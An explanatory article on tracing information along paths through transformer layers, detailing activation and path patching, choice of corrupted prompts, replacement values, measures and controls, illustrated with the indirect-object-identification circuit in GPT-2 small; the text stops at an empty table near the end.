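# Tracing information along chosen paths through transformer layers, and testing whether a path is specific to a behaviour

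## How information moves between transformer layers

Path tracing is a technique in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the internal computations of neural networks. It applies mainly to transformers, the type of network used in most current language models. A transformer computes its answer in a series of layers, and each layer can use the results of earlier ones. Researchers trace a path to learn whether a piece of information, such as a name in the prompt, reaches the answer by a particular route through those layers. They alter the information on that route alone and measure how much the answer changes.

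The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. After the last layer, it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, for being the next token. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

The sensible next token after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" is "Mary". This task, naming the person who receives the object, is called indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 small performs it. GPT-2 small is a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, which is tiny by current standards. The paper's account is still a common test case for new methods, and the Mary and John prompt is the running example from here on.

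### The residual stream

Every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the token and its position. Each layer then adds to it, using two kinds of component. Attention heads move information from one token position to another. An MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately and transforms the information already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as

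$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k)$$

where $h_0$ is the starting vector and $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ is itself the sum of the outputs of all the heads in layer $k$.

This formula contains only additions, so the output of a head in layer 2 is still one of the terms in the sum when layer 9 takes its input. A head in layer 9 can therefore respond to that output directly, whatever layers 3 to 8 do. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this connection with "virtual weights", the product of the earlier component's output weights and the later component's input weights. They describe how strongly the later component responds to what the earlier one wrote.

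A model may not use every possible connection between its components. Each head reads from and writes to only a small part of the residual stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions out of hundreds or thousands, so two heads can easily use parts that do not overlap. A component between them can also cancel an earlier contribution by adding its negative. Experiments are therefore needed to find out which connections a model uses.

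The additive picture needs two qualifications. First, transformers rescale the stream before each component reads it, a step called layer normalisation, so the size of one contribution depends somewhat on all the others. Second, some newer designs change the stream itself. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) describes hyper-connections, which replace the single stream with several parallel ones and learned mixing between them. It also describes a variant from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek that constrains the mixing. Anyone tracing paths in such a model first has to work out which components can feed which.

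### Queries, keys and values

A head computes three vectors at each token position by multiplying the residual stream there by three weight matrices. These are the query, the key and the value. To produce its output at position $t$, the head compares the query at $t$ with the keys at $t$ and at every earlier position $s$. Softmax turns the resulting scores into attention weights that add up to 1, and the head then averages the value vectors using those weights:

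$$A_{t,s} = \mathrm{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{output}_t = W_O \sum_s A_{t,s}\, v_s$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and $W_O$ is the matrix that maps the result back into the stream.

Suppose a head at the final token, "to", gives "Mary" a score of 3 and "John" a score of 1, and ignore all other tokens. The attention weights are then 0.88 and 0.12, so the head copies mostly from "Mary". An earlier component can change what the head copies in two ways. If it changes the query so that both names score 2, the weights become 0.5 and 0.5, and the head copies equally from both names even though the value vectors are the same as before. If it instead changes the value vector at "Mary" and leaves the scores alone, the head still copies mostly from "Mary", but the information it copies is different.

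Elhage and colleagues treat these as separable operations. Queries and keys determine where a head takes information from, while values determine what it takes. An earlier head can feed a later one through any of the three inputs, and the IOI mechanism in GPT-2 small uses all of them. Wang and colleagues label heads by layer and number, counting from zero, so 9.9 is the tenth head of the tenth layer. One chain through their account runs as follows:

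1. Head 4.11 copies information about the first "John" to the next token, "went".
2. That information enters the key of head 5.5 at "went". Working from the second "John", head 5.5 finds the match, and its output marks the name as a repeat and indicates where it first occurred.
3. Head 8.6, at the final "to", attends to the second "John" and picks up this signal through its value input.
4. The output of head 8.6 changes the query of head 9.9, also at "to". Head 9.9 then attends less to "John" and more to "Mary", and copies "Mary" towards the output.

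Wang and colleagues call heads like 8.6 S-Inhibition heads because these heads reduce attention to the subject of the sentence. They call heads like 9.9 Name Movers.

### Paths and edges

A path is an ordered chain of components at stated token positions, such as the chain above, in which each component's output feeds the next. An edge is a single link in a path. It runs from a sender, the component whose output matters, to a receiver, the particular input where that output arrives. For example, "head 8.6 to the query of head 9.9" is an edge, while "head 8.6 to head 9.9" is vaguer because it doesn't specify which of three inputs carries the effect. The token positions matter because the same head may do something different at another token.

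The number of paths grows much faster than the number of edges as layers are added. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) counts the edges in a two-layer transformer, treating each layer's attention heads as one block. The first attention block has one source, the starting vector. The first MLP block has two, the second attention block three, the second MLP block four and the final output five, which makes 15 edges. A path can pass through or bypass each of the four blocks, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 paths. The same arithmetic gives 325 edges and 16,777,216 paths for 12 layers, which have 24 blocks.

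Counting each head separately gives far more paths. In *Attention is not all you need*, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) let a path go through one of $H$ heads in each layer or skip the layer, which gives $(H+1)^L$ paths over $L$ layers. With two layers of two heads, one path skips both layers, four use a single head, and four use a head in each layer, for a total of nine. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it has $13^{12}$ paths, or about 23 trillion, without counting routes through the MLP blocks.

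Most paths through a transformer are long, but Dong and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that attention networks with skip connections rely heavily on short ones. GPT-2 small has 9,504 paths that use exactly two attention heads and 380,160 that use exactly three. The first head in a pair can feed the query, key or value of the second, so the 9,504 pairs give 28,512 edges, before separating them by token position. A researcher can test all of these edges in a small model, but needs a hypothesis or a shortcut to study longer paths.

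### Activation patching

Activation patching is the basic experiment for finding which components matter. An activation is the value a component produces when the model runs. The experimenter replaces it with the value the same component produced on a different prompt, lets the rest of the computation proceed, and measures the change in the model's answer.

The experiment uses two prompts. The clean prompt, here the sentence in which John gives the book, produces the behaviour. The corrupted prompt differs from it only in the information of interest. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" gives "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a book to", for which the right answer is "John". Both prompts have the same number of tokens, so each position in one corresponds to a position in the other. Much of the model's work is the same for both, such as processing English and predicting that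 a name comes next. Components that do only this work produce nearly the same activations on the two prompts, so swapping those activations has little effect. The experiment therefore picks out the components that respond to the difference between the prompts.

Researchers usually score the answer by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. In the example, this is logit("Mary") − logit("John") for both prompts, so a negative value means the model gives "John" the higher logit. Over 100,000 IOI prompts, Wang and colleagues found an average difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small, which gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

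Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend the logit difference because each component adds something to the residual stream and so adds a roughly fixed amount to this measure. Probabilities change less regularly, since the same increase of 2 in a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Subtracting one logit from the other also cancels the effect of any component that raises both names' logits equally.

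Patching can go in either direction:

- Noising puts corrupted values into a clean run. If the logit difference falls, the model needed the original values in order to keep up the behaviour.
- Denoising puts clean values into a corrupted run. If the logit difference recovers, those values were enough to restore the behaviour.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe denoising as three runs. The first is on the clean prompt, storing the activations. The second is on the corrupted prompt, to get a baseline, and the third is on the corrupted prompt again with one stored activation put in. They report the result as a fraction of the gap between the two prompts:

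$$\text{recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

With a clean score of 3.5, a corrupted score of −3.5 and a patched score of 0, recovery is 0.5. The method has changed little since. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) applies the same method and measure to attention heads in models that process both images and text.

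Wang and colleagues ran a noising experiment on this kind of prompt pair. In the clean run, they replaced the outputs of the four S-Inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) with outputs from prompts in which the two names had exchanged roles. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model preferred the wrong name almost as strongly as it had preferred the right one. Because the corrupted prompts are the same task with the names reversed, their own logit difference should be near −3.55. On that assumption, these four heads out of 144 account for 6.71 of the 7.10 gap between the clean and corrupted runs, or about 95%.

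Noising and denoising can give different results, because the effect of one component can depend on the state of the rest of the model. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measured an effect of 0.29 for head 9.9 by noising and 2.58 by denoising.

### What patching a single head leaves open

When an experimenter replaces the output of a head, the new value enters the residual stream and becomes available to every later component. The measured change therefore combines the effects of all paths starting at that head.

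Heimersheim and Nanda give a simple case of the ambiguity. Component A may affect the output only through component B, or it may affect the output directly while B also reads from A and strengthens or weakens the signal. If patching A lowers the logit difference by 2, the whole drop runs through B in the first arrangement. In the second, 1.5 might come from the direct path and 0.5 from the path through B. Ordinary patching measures a drop of 2 in both cases.

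The S-Inhibition result has the same gap. A shift of 6.71 shows that the four heads matter a great deal, but it is equally consistent with their writing a name directly into the output. To establish that the heads act largely through the queries of the Name Movers, Wang and colleagues needed path patching, a form of activation patching in which the replacement can affect the answer only through a specified path.

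Patching heads one at a time can also miss parts of a route. Zhang and Nanda patched individual heads on 500 IOI prompts, using the same corruption as here, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they measured effects by logit difference, they detected three of the four S-Inhibition heads but only one of the three main Name Movers, even though the Name Movers are the last step before the output.

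A large effect may also have little to do with the behaviour being studied. Zhang and Nanda note that the first MLP block in GPT-2 strongly influences the output whatever the task. Damaging that block would harm performance on IOI, and a path through it could have a large effect, but the same would be true for many other prompts. Barez and colleagues therefore list specificity as a separate requirement for causal claims, alongside showing that the components are necessary and sufficient for the behaviour.

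Someone who proposes a path therefore has to find out whether the effect travels along this path rather than another that starts from the same component. They also have to find out whether the path is specific to the behaviour, or whether disturbing it would do similar damage to many other behaviours.

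## Stating the claim and choosing prompts and measures

"The S-Inhibition heads steer the Name Movers" is hard to test as it stands. It leaves open which input of the Name Movers matters, at which token, and how the answer should change, so almost any result could count in its favour. A testable path claim states six things:

- the sender
- the receiver, including which input (query, key, value or final output)
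- the token positions of both
- the behaviour, expressed as a number
- the prompts that the claim covers
- the direction in which the number should move, and preferably how far

The claim should also specify which components the path may pass through between its endpoints. Wang and colleagues treat a path as direct if it runs through the residual stream and MLP blocks but not through another attention head. Under that convention, the path from head 8.6 to the query of head 9.9 includes the route through the MLP block of layer 8.

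The token positions an experimenter patches affect what the result means. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) ranks heads by patching them while a model writes out a deduction. Patching at the tokens that differ between the prompts picks out heads that read facts, while patching at the token just before the next piece of reasoning picks out heads that help select that piece.

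### Three meanings of "specific"

A researcher who calls a path "specific" could mean any of three things. The names below are not standard terms, and the division is just a convenient way to order the tests.

- Sender specificity: this sender has a larger effect along the route than comparable senders have.
- Information specificity: the effect depends on the information the path supposedly carries, and a similar disturbance with other content would not produce it.
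- Behaviour specificity: disturbing the path harms the behaviour under study more than it harms other behaviours.

Each claim needs its own control. To test whether a path is specific to its sending heads, the control is a set of other heads. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied why language models switch from the correct multiple-choice answer to one suggested by a cue in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B." They call this switch a flip. In Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, they proposed a path from "readers", heads that attend to the cued letter, to later "writers". Resetting three readers to their values from the prompt without the cue reversed 17 of 76 flips, but only 1 with the writers held fixed. Resetting three random heads from the same range of layers reversed 10 flips, but only 3 with the writers held fixed. The writers pass on the effects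 of other heads too, so the path is not specific to the readers.

To test information specificity, the experimenter keeps the same sender and changes the information it carries. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, found five heads in a Qwen model that seemed to handle clock arithmetic. Removing them lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 on time questions and by at most 0.486 on other questions, which is evidence of behaviour specificity. Quirke then copied the leading head's output from an addition question into a subtraction question. If that output carried the instruction to add, the answer that addition would give should become more likely. Its log-probability rose by 1.209, but it rose more, by 1.338, when the copied output came from a question that needed the same computation as the target. The test therefore gave no sign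 that the head carried the operation, even though the head mattered for time questions.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) controls for both the information and the sender. The information control takes the replacement values from a prompt with the same rule but different random tokens. The sender control patches an equal number of random heads from outside the circuit. The paper attributes an effect to the circuit only if it is larger than the effect of either control.

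Showing that a path is specific to one behaviour requires measuring its effect on other tasks, or at least on ordinary prompts. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) examines models that follow wrong labels in the examples they receive. Setting the identified heads to zero did not reduce the error, and it lowered accuracy on control prompts with correct labels. The paper concludes that these heads promote labels in general.

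### Choosing the corrupted prompt

The choice of corrupted prompt determines which components patching can find. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example "The Colosseum is in". Replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre traces where the model handles the landmark, while translating the prompt into Italian traces where it stores the language. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) applies the same idea to multiple-choice questions, using one corrupted prompt that changes the right answer's symbol and another that changes its content.

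One of two common choices for the Mary and John prompt is the swap from the previous section, which turns the second "John" into "Mary". Both prompts then contain a repeated name, so a head that only detects that *some* name occurs twice gives nearly the same output on each, and patching does not reveal it. The swap isolates information about which name the sentence repeats and where that name first appeared.

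The other choice uses three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a book to". This keeps the grammar but removes the original names and the repetition. Wang and colleagues use such prompts for path patching because patching any path that the task needs should then cause a large drop. But a drop doesn't show which part of the removed information the path carried. The two choices can also rank heads differently, so anyone making a claim should say which choice it rests on.

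Swapped names also make it easier than unrelated names to distinguish a transfer of information from damage. With swapped names, the clean and corrupted logit differences are about 3.5 and −3.5. With unrelated names, the corrupted prompt favours neither "Mary" nor "John", so its logit difference should average about 0. A patch that merely destroys the model's ability to tell the names apart also gives about 0.

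| Experiment | Result of general damage | Result of transferring the right information |
|---|---|---|
| Noising, swapped names | falls towards 0 | falls below 0 |
| Noising, unrelated names | falls towards 0 | falls towards 0 |
| Denoising, swapped names | rises towards 0 | rises above 0 |
| Denoising, unrelated names | stays near 0 | rises above 0 |

A recovery of 0.5 with swapped names is therefore ambiguous. The patch may have supplied half of the information about "Mary", or it may only have removed the preference for "John".

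More carefully designed prompts can separate two kinds of information in the same output. The S-Inhibition heads might tell the Name Movers to avoid the name "John", or to avoid the position where the repeated name first appeared. Wang and colleagues patched these heads with outputs from prompts that changed one signal at a time. Exchanging the first two names gives "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a book to". "John" is still the repeated name, but its first position has changed. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99. Random new names in the original arrangement left it at 2.45. Their six combinations roughly fit

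$$LD \approx 2.31\,P + 0.99\,T$$

where $P$ is 1 for the original position and −1 for the reversed one, and $T$ is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name. Reversing the position costs about 4.6 and reversing the name about 2.0. A claim that these heads carry "the name John" would miss most of their effect.

### Choosing the replacement value

Suppose a head writes 12 units in some direction when "Mary" is the right answer and 8 when "John" is, with a mean of 10. On a clean "Mary" prompt, an experimenter could replace the 12 with zero (zero ablation), with the mean (mean ablation), or with the 8 from a swapped prompt (resampling).

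Zero ablation changes the output by 12 units, but only 4 of those distinguish the two answers. Later components may depend on the constant part, so a large effect may be unrelated to the names. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results in practice.

Mean ablation keeps whatever is constant across the reference prompts and removes what varies, so the reference prompts must be chosen as carefully as a corrupted prompt. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so an average over IOI sentences would preserve the signal that a name was repeated. Wang and colleagues instead average over sentences with three unrelated names. They do this separately for each sentence template, because the same token position can hold a verb in one template and a noun in another. Even a well-chosen mean may be a value the head never produces.

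Resampling inserts a value that the head produced on another prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda generally recommend it because it changes chosen features while controlling for others and tends to keep the model closer to its normal operation. The result depends on which prompt supplies the value, so experimenters average over many pairs of prompts, and Wang and colleagues use more than 200.

An older method creates the corrupted run by adding random noise to the vectors of key tokens. Zhang and Nanda found that this can disrupt more than the information of interest. On clean prompts, the Name Movers put 0.58 of their attention on the right name. After noise, they put 0.26 on the right name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the S-Inhibition heads recovered all of the lost logit difference after a name swap (a fraction of 1.04), but only 0.49 of it after noise.

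### Choosing the measure

The logit difference is the usual measure for the reasons given earlier, but it can rise either because the right answer's logit rose or because the wrong answer's logit fell. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the individual logits or log-probabilities as well.

Probability can miss components that work against the right answer, such as head 11.10 in GPT-2 small. In Zhang and Nanda's swapped prompts, the original right name had an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03 on average. Their cut-off for detecting a head was a change of about −0.027, and head 11.10 fell short at −0.022. The logit difference has no such lower limit, and it did detect the head.

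Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole output distribution before and after the patch:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{clean}}\,\|\,P_{\text{patched}}) = \sum_w P_{\text{clean}}(w)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{clean}}(w)}{P_{\text{patched}}(w)}$$

The sum runs over every token $w$ in the vocabulary. If a patch makes "the" more likely and lowers the probabilities of both names by the same factor, the logit difference stays the same but the KL divergence rises. The KL divergence doesn't show whether a change helped or harmed the right answer, so it can't test a prediction about the direction of the change. It is more useful as a second measure, since a large KL divergence with little change in the logit difference suggests that the patch mostly affected something other than the choice between the names.

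Accuracy only registers changes that cross a threshold. If a patch lowers the logit difference from 3.56 to 1.00, the model has lost 72% of its preference for "Mary" but still answers correctly. If a second patch then lowers it from 1.00 to −0.10, measuring by accuracy would attribute the error entirely to the second patch. Accuracy also can't move further once it reaches 0 or 100%. Heimersheim and Nanda consider it better suited to confirming a finished hypothesis than to searching for one, because correct answers are often what matters in the end.

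Gupta and colleagues use a measure of this kind. They count flips and define recovery as the share of flips that a patch reverses, not as a fraction of the logit-difference gap. They also report a continuous measure, the rise in the cued option's probability, and check whether the letter with the highest logit is the one the model writes. The two letters matched on 94% to 100% of prompts for the instruction-tuned models they checked, but less often for base models.

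A measurement at the receiver can support the measurement at the output. If a path acts through the query of head 9.9, patching it should change how much that head attends to "Mary".

### Selecting heads and testing them on different prompts

A search for the head with the largest effect tends to overstate that head's effect. Suppose all 144 heads in GPT-2 small had no effect, and each measurement had independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 logits. The largest of the 144 measurements would still average about 0.26 logits. On new prompts, that head's measured effect would average zero.

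Experimenters choose heads on one set of prompts and test them on another. For Gemma-2-2b, Gupta and colleagues chose heads using flips 12 to 31 and validated them on flips 32 to 51. The two sets were less separate in some of their other models. In Llama-3.1-8B, two of every ten test flips were also used for selection, and a test flip could share its question with a selection flip that used another type of cue.

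Prompts that share a feature, such as a template or a name, should therefore go on the same side of the split. Wang and colleagues generated their IOI sentences from 15 templates, so a random split of sentences would put every template on both sides. Splitting by template and by name is a harder test. Another option is to choose the heads before the new experiment begins. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) does this with heads taken partly from Gupta and colleagues, and compares them with random heads matched by layer.

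Even with new prompts, an experimenter who has seen the results can choose the measure, controls or threshold that makes the path look best, so the rule for passing should also be set before collecting data. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) tested whether a Name Mover's measured effect stays the same after an S-Inhibition head changes. Before collecting data on 24 new prompts, they registered two limits on how much the effect could change and a comparison with control heads. All eight sentence templates met both limits, but the comparison remained unresolved because most of the control measurements were too close to the computation's numerical noise. The rule required every criterion to pass, so they still describe the result as exploratory.

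A rule fixed in advance can still be too easy to meet. One of their limits was 0.10 logits, more than ten times the 0.007 they had seen in exploratory work, and they note that their relative limit is more informative.

Gupta and colleagues list thirteen rules that their experiments did not meet. One rule required a chosen band of layers to have more than twice the effect of the strongest control set. The experiment did not meet this rule in one model, where some random control sets included a layer with an important writer head. New controls without that layer gave the expected result, but the researchers still list the original rule as a failure. The dates of the rules come from the researchers' own log, which has no external timestamps, so these dates are weaker evidence than a public registration would be.

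*Patching the Protocol* (2026) offers a checklist for studies in which language models propose candidate solutions, but several items also apply to path tracing. Researchers should evaluate the held-out set once per rule and never present borderline results as successes. They should also allow a verdict of "uncertain" when the experiment can't settle the question.

### A complete claim for the Mary and John prompt

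The claim below is about how a single edge affects the answer. The numerical limits are illustrative, and in a real study researchers would set them after a pilot on separate prompts.

| Part of the claim | Statement |
|---|---|
| Sender | Output of head 8.6 at the final "to" |
| Receiver | Query of head 9.9 at the same token; detours through MLP blocks count, but detours through other heads do not |
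| Information | Which name the sentence repeats and where it first appears |
| Behaviour | Logit("Mary") − logit("John") |
| Prompts | IOI sentences in both name orders, with templates and names that played no part in choosing the heads |
| Replacement | Value of head 8.6 on the same sentence with the names' roles swapped |
| Prediction | The logit difference falls, and head 9.9 shifts attention from "Mary" to "John" |
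| Sender control | The same test with each of the 20 heads in layers 7 and 8 that are not S-Inhibition heads; head 8.6 must cause the largest drop |
| Information control | Values from a sentence with the same names in the same roles but another place and object, and random changes of the same size as the real one; each must cause less than a quarter of the main drop |
| Behaviour control | The same edge on another task that GPT-2 small performs well; the drop, as a share of that task's clean score, must be less than half as large |

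The rule for the sender control has a false-positive rate of about 5%, because head 8.6 would come first by chance in 1 of 21 cases if it were no different from the other 20 heads. Each of the three controls should also have its own verdict. For example, if head 8.6 passed the information control but several other heads caused larger drops, the claim of sender specificity would fail, though the edge could still carry the repeated-name signal.

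## Path patching step by step

Path patching measures how much of a sender's effect reaches the answer through a chosen receiver. Wang and colleagues introduced the method in their study of the IOI task, and most later versions change only one or two of its steps.

### The four passes

A pass is one run of the model on one prompt. Testing the edge from head 7.9 to the query of head 9.9, both at the final "to", takes four passes:

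1. Run the corrupted prompt and record the output of head 7.9.
2. Run the clean prompt and record the output of every head.
3. Run the clean prompt again, giving head 7.9 its corrupted output and freezing every other head at its clean output. Let the MLP blocks and layer normalisation respond as usual. Save the query that head 9.9 would now compute, but don't let the head use it.
4. Run the clean prompt a last time, with head 7.9 back to normal, and insert the saved query into head 9.9. Let everything after that respond, and compare the logit difference with its value in pass 2.

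Freezing the other heads in pass 3 prevents the change from reaching head 9.9 indirectly. Any of the 12 heads in layer 8 could otherwise read the output of head 7.9 and pass an altered version on to head 9.9, but a frozen head writes its clean output whatever it reads. In pass 4, the corrupted output of head 7.9 is no longer in the residual stream, so the change can reach the answer only through the receiver, head 9.9.

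The receiver can also be the final residual stream, from which the model computes its logits. Path patching then measures the sender's direct effect on the answer. If there are several receivers, such as the queries of all three Name Movers, the experimenter saves them all in pass 3 and inserts them together in pass 4.

Passes 1 and 2 can be reused for every sender, and each sender needs two more passes. Testing all 108 heads in layers 0 to 8 against the query of head 9.9 therefore takes 2 + 2 × 108 = 218 passes for each pair of prompts, or 43,600 for 200 pairs.

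### A toy example

Suppose a sender A outputs 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. A receiver B outputs 1.5 times whatever it receives from A, and the logit difference is the sum of their outputs. On the clean prompt, B outputs 3 and the logit difference is 5.

| Experiment | A's value at the output | A's value at B | B | Logit difference | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | |
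| Activation patching of A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Path patching, A to output | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Path patching, A to B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Activation patching measures a total effect of 5. Path patching splits this into a direct effect of 2 on the output and an effect of 3 through B.

The two parts add up to the total only because this toy model is linear. If the logit difference were A × B instead, its clean value would be 6, and each of the three patches would reduce it to 0. Each path effect would be 6, and so would the total effect. Transformers contain many such products, for example between queries and keys, so the effects of separate paths may not add up to the total.

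### Which routes count as direct

The MLP blocks are recomputed in pass 3, so the edge between two heads includes the routes through those blocks. There are $j-i$ MLP blocks between a head in layer $i$ and a head in layer $j$, and a signal can go through or around each one, which gives $2^{j-i}$ routes. For example, there are 2 routes from head 8.6 to head 9.9 and 256 from head 0.1 to head 8.6.

Freezing the MLP blocks as well leaves only the direct path through the residual stream, and this can change the result. Suppose a head writes 2 and an MLP block between it and the receiver cancels this by writing −2. If the block is recomputed after the head is patched to 0, it writes 0 too, and the receiver's input doesn't change. If the block is frozen, it still writes −2, and the receiver's input falls by 2.

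Wang and colleagues found that knocking out any single MLP block after the first did little harm to performance on the IOI task, but knocking out all of those blocks together lowered the logit difference from 3.56 to −1.1. The task clearly depends on the MLP blocks, so a claim about an edge should state how the experiment treated them.

*How To Do Patching Fast*, a guide to efficient implementations, calls the version of path patching with frozen MLP blocks "edge patching". This version takes much less computation. Because no component between the sender and receiver responds, the change in the receiver's input equals the change in the sender's output, so the experimenter can add that difference directly to the receiver's input during a single run. This shortcut doesn't work when MLP blocks count as part of the edge, because the experimenter then has to compute how they respond.

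### Tracing the IOI circuit back from the output

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They tested which heads affect it directly, then made those heads the receivers and tested which earlier heads feed them, and so on. Their corrupted prompts contained three unrelated names.

The search began at the final "to", with the output as the receiver. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, the Name Movers, caused large drops in the logit difference. To check that these heads copy names, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a given name, by multiplying the residual stream at that name by the head's value and output matrices. For all three heads, the name had one of the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10, the Negative Name Movers, raised the logit difference.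 These heads also attend to "Mary", but they lower its logit.

Wang and colleagues chose the Name Movers' queries as the next receiver, rather than their values or keys. The values seemed only to copy names. The key at "Mary" can't contain information about which name the sentence repeats, because "Mary" comes before the second "John" and a token can't receive information from later ones. Path patching into the queries identified the four S-Inhibition heads. Patching all four into the queries at once moved the Name Movers' attention away from "Mary" and towards the first "John", as the proposed mechanism predicts.

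The S-Inhibition heads put about half of their attention (0.51) on the second "John", so the third round tested what reaches them there. Four heads had clear effects through the values:

- Heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend from the second "John" to the first. Wang and colleagues call them Duplicate Token heads.
- Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend from the second "John" to "went", the token after the first "John". These are induction heads, a type that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to whatever followed it.

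Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 helped the task through the keys of the S-Inhibition heads, while heads 0.1 and 3.0, which help through the values, hurt it through the keys. Patching keys and values together would have mixed these effects. The queries showed no significant effect.

The last round tested the induction heads' keys at "went" and found heads 2.2 and 4.11. Both attend mainly to the previous token, so they are called Previous Token heads.

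| Group | Heads | Job | Acts through | Circuit's logit difference without the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name Movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy the name they attend to | Output at "to" | 2.11 |
| Negative Name Movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of that name | Output at "to" | 4.07 |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn attention away from the repeated name | Query of the Name Movers at "to" | 0.24 |
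| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 3.0; also 0.10 | Find the earlier copy of the name | Value of the S-Inhibition heads at the second "John"; key for 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9; also 5.8, 5.9 | Find the token after the earlier copy | Value of the S-Inhibition heads at the second "John"; key for 5.8 and 5.9 | 0.97 |
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy each token's identity to the next position | Key of the induction heads at "went" | 1.31 |

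The last column comes from knockouts, which remove a group's effect along all its routes. The baseline for these measurements is 2.62, the value for the intact circuit. Elsewhere the paper reports a gap of 0.46 between the circuit and the full model, which implies a value of 3.10 for the intact circuit, so small differences in the column mean little. Removing the Name Movers has a surprisingly small effect because eight backup heads compensate for much of the loss.

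Wang and colleagues also tested what the Duplicate Token and induction heads pass on. They replaced the outputs of these heads with values from sentences in which the repeated name first appears in the other position. This caused at least 88% of the drop produced by patching the S-Inhibition heads. Values from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position caused less than 8% of that drop. This part of the route therefore carries the position where the repeated name first appears. The S-Inhibition heads also pass on the name itself, which they must get some other way, perhaps directly from the encoding of "John" at the token they attend to.

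Other researchers have reproduced the trace. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) followed the same steps in a larger model. Patching into the queries of its mover heads led to three inhibition heads (12.3, 13.4 and 13.14), and patching into their values led to induction and duplicate-token heads. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) added a score that divides the absolute effect of the heads with a known role by the absolute effect of all heads, at each of three levels. A low score would mean that the circuit diagram omits most of the heads' effect on the receivers.

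The table also omits a lot of detail. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) wrote out the full circuit, connecting every member of a group to every member of the groups it feeds, treating queries, keys and values separately, and including the MLP blocks. The resulting circuit had 1,041 edges and a logit difference of 3.24, compared with 4.11 for the whole model on the same prompts.

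Path patching also works in larger models. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied off-by-one addition, in which the examples in the prompt give every sum as one too high. In Gemma-2 9B, path patching traced the behaviour back from four heads in the last two layers to six heads that supply the "add one" step, and then to eight previous-token heads. Each patch's score is the change it causes in the logit difference, divided by the gap in logit difference between the two prompts. On this scale, 0 means no effect and −1 means the behaviour is gone, so each score is the recovery fraction minus 1. Papers use different scoring conventions, so their numbers can't be compared without checking how each was calculated.

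### Separating queries, keys and values

Traylor, Merullo and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations*, tested keys in a model whose small size makes the results easier to interpret. It has two layers of two heads, with no MLP blocks and no layer normalisation. The model reads a sequence of symbols, each with an instruction to store it in one of two memory registers or to ignore it, and predicts whether a new symbol matches the stored one.

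The senders were the two heads in the first layer, and the receivers were the keys of the two heads in the second. Traylor and colleagues changed one "store" to "ignore" in the corrupted sequence and patched only the keys for that item. Attention moved away from the item in every case, as it did when they changed the item's register instead. When they changed the register of an earlier item that the model no longer needed, attention stayed where it was.

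A change in attention can show that a key or query matters. To find out what information it carries, an experimenter can design prompts so that each kind of information leads to a different answer. Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) did this in *How VLMs Plan What's Next* with Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes images and text. Each image was a row of panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and the question asked for the letter inside a named shape. The source run, which supplied the replacement values, used a different image and question from the target run.

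| What the heads took from the source run | Answer that this should produce | How often it did |
|---|---|---|
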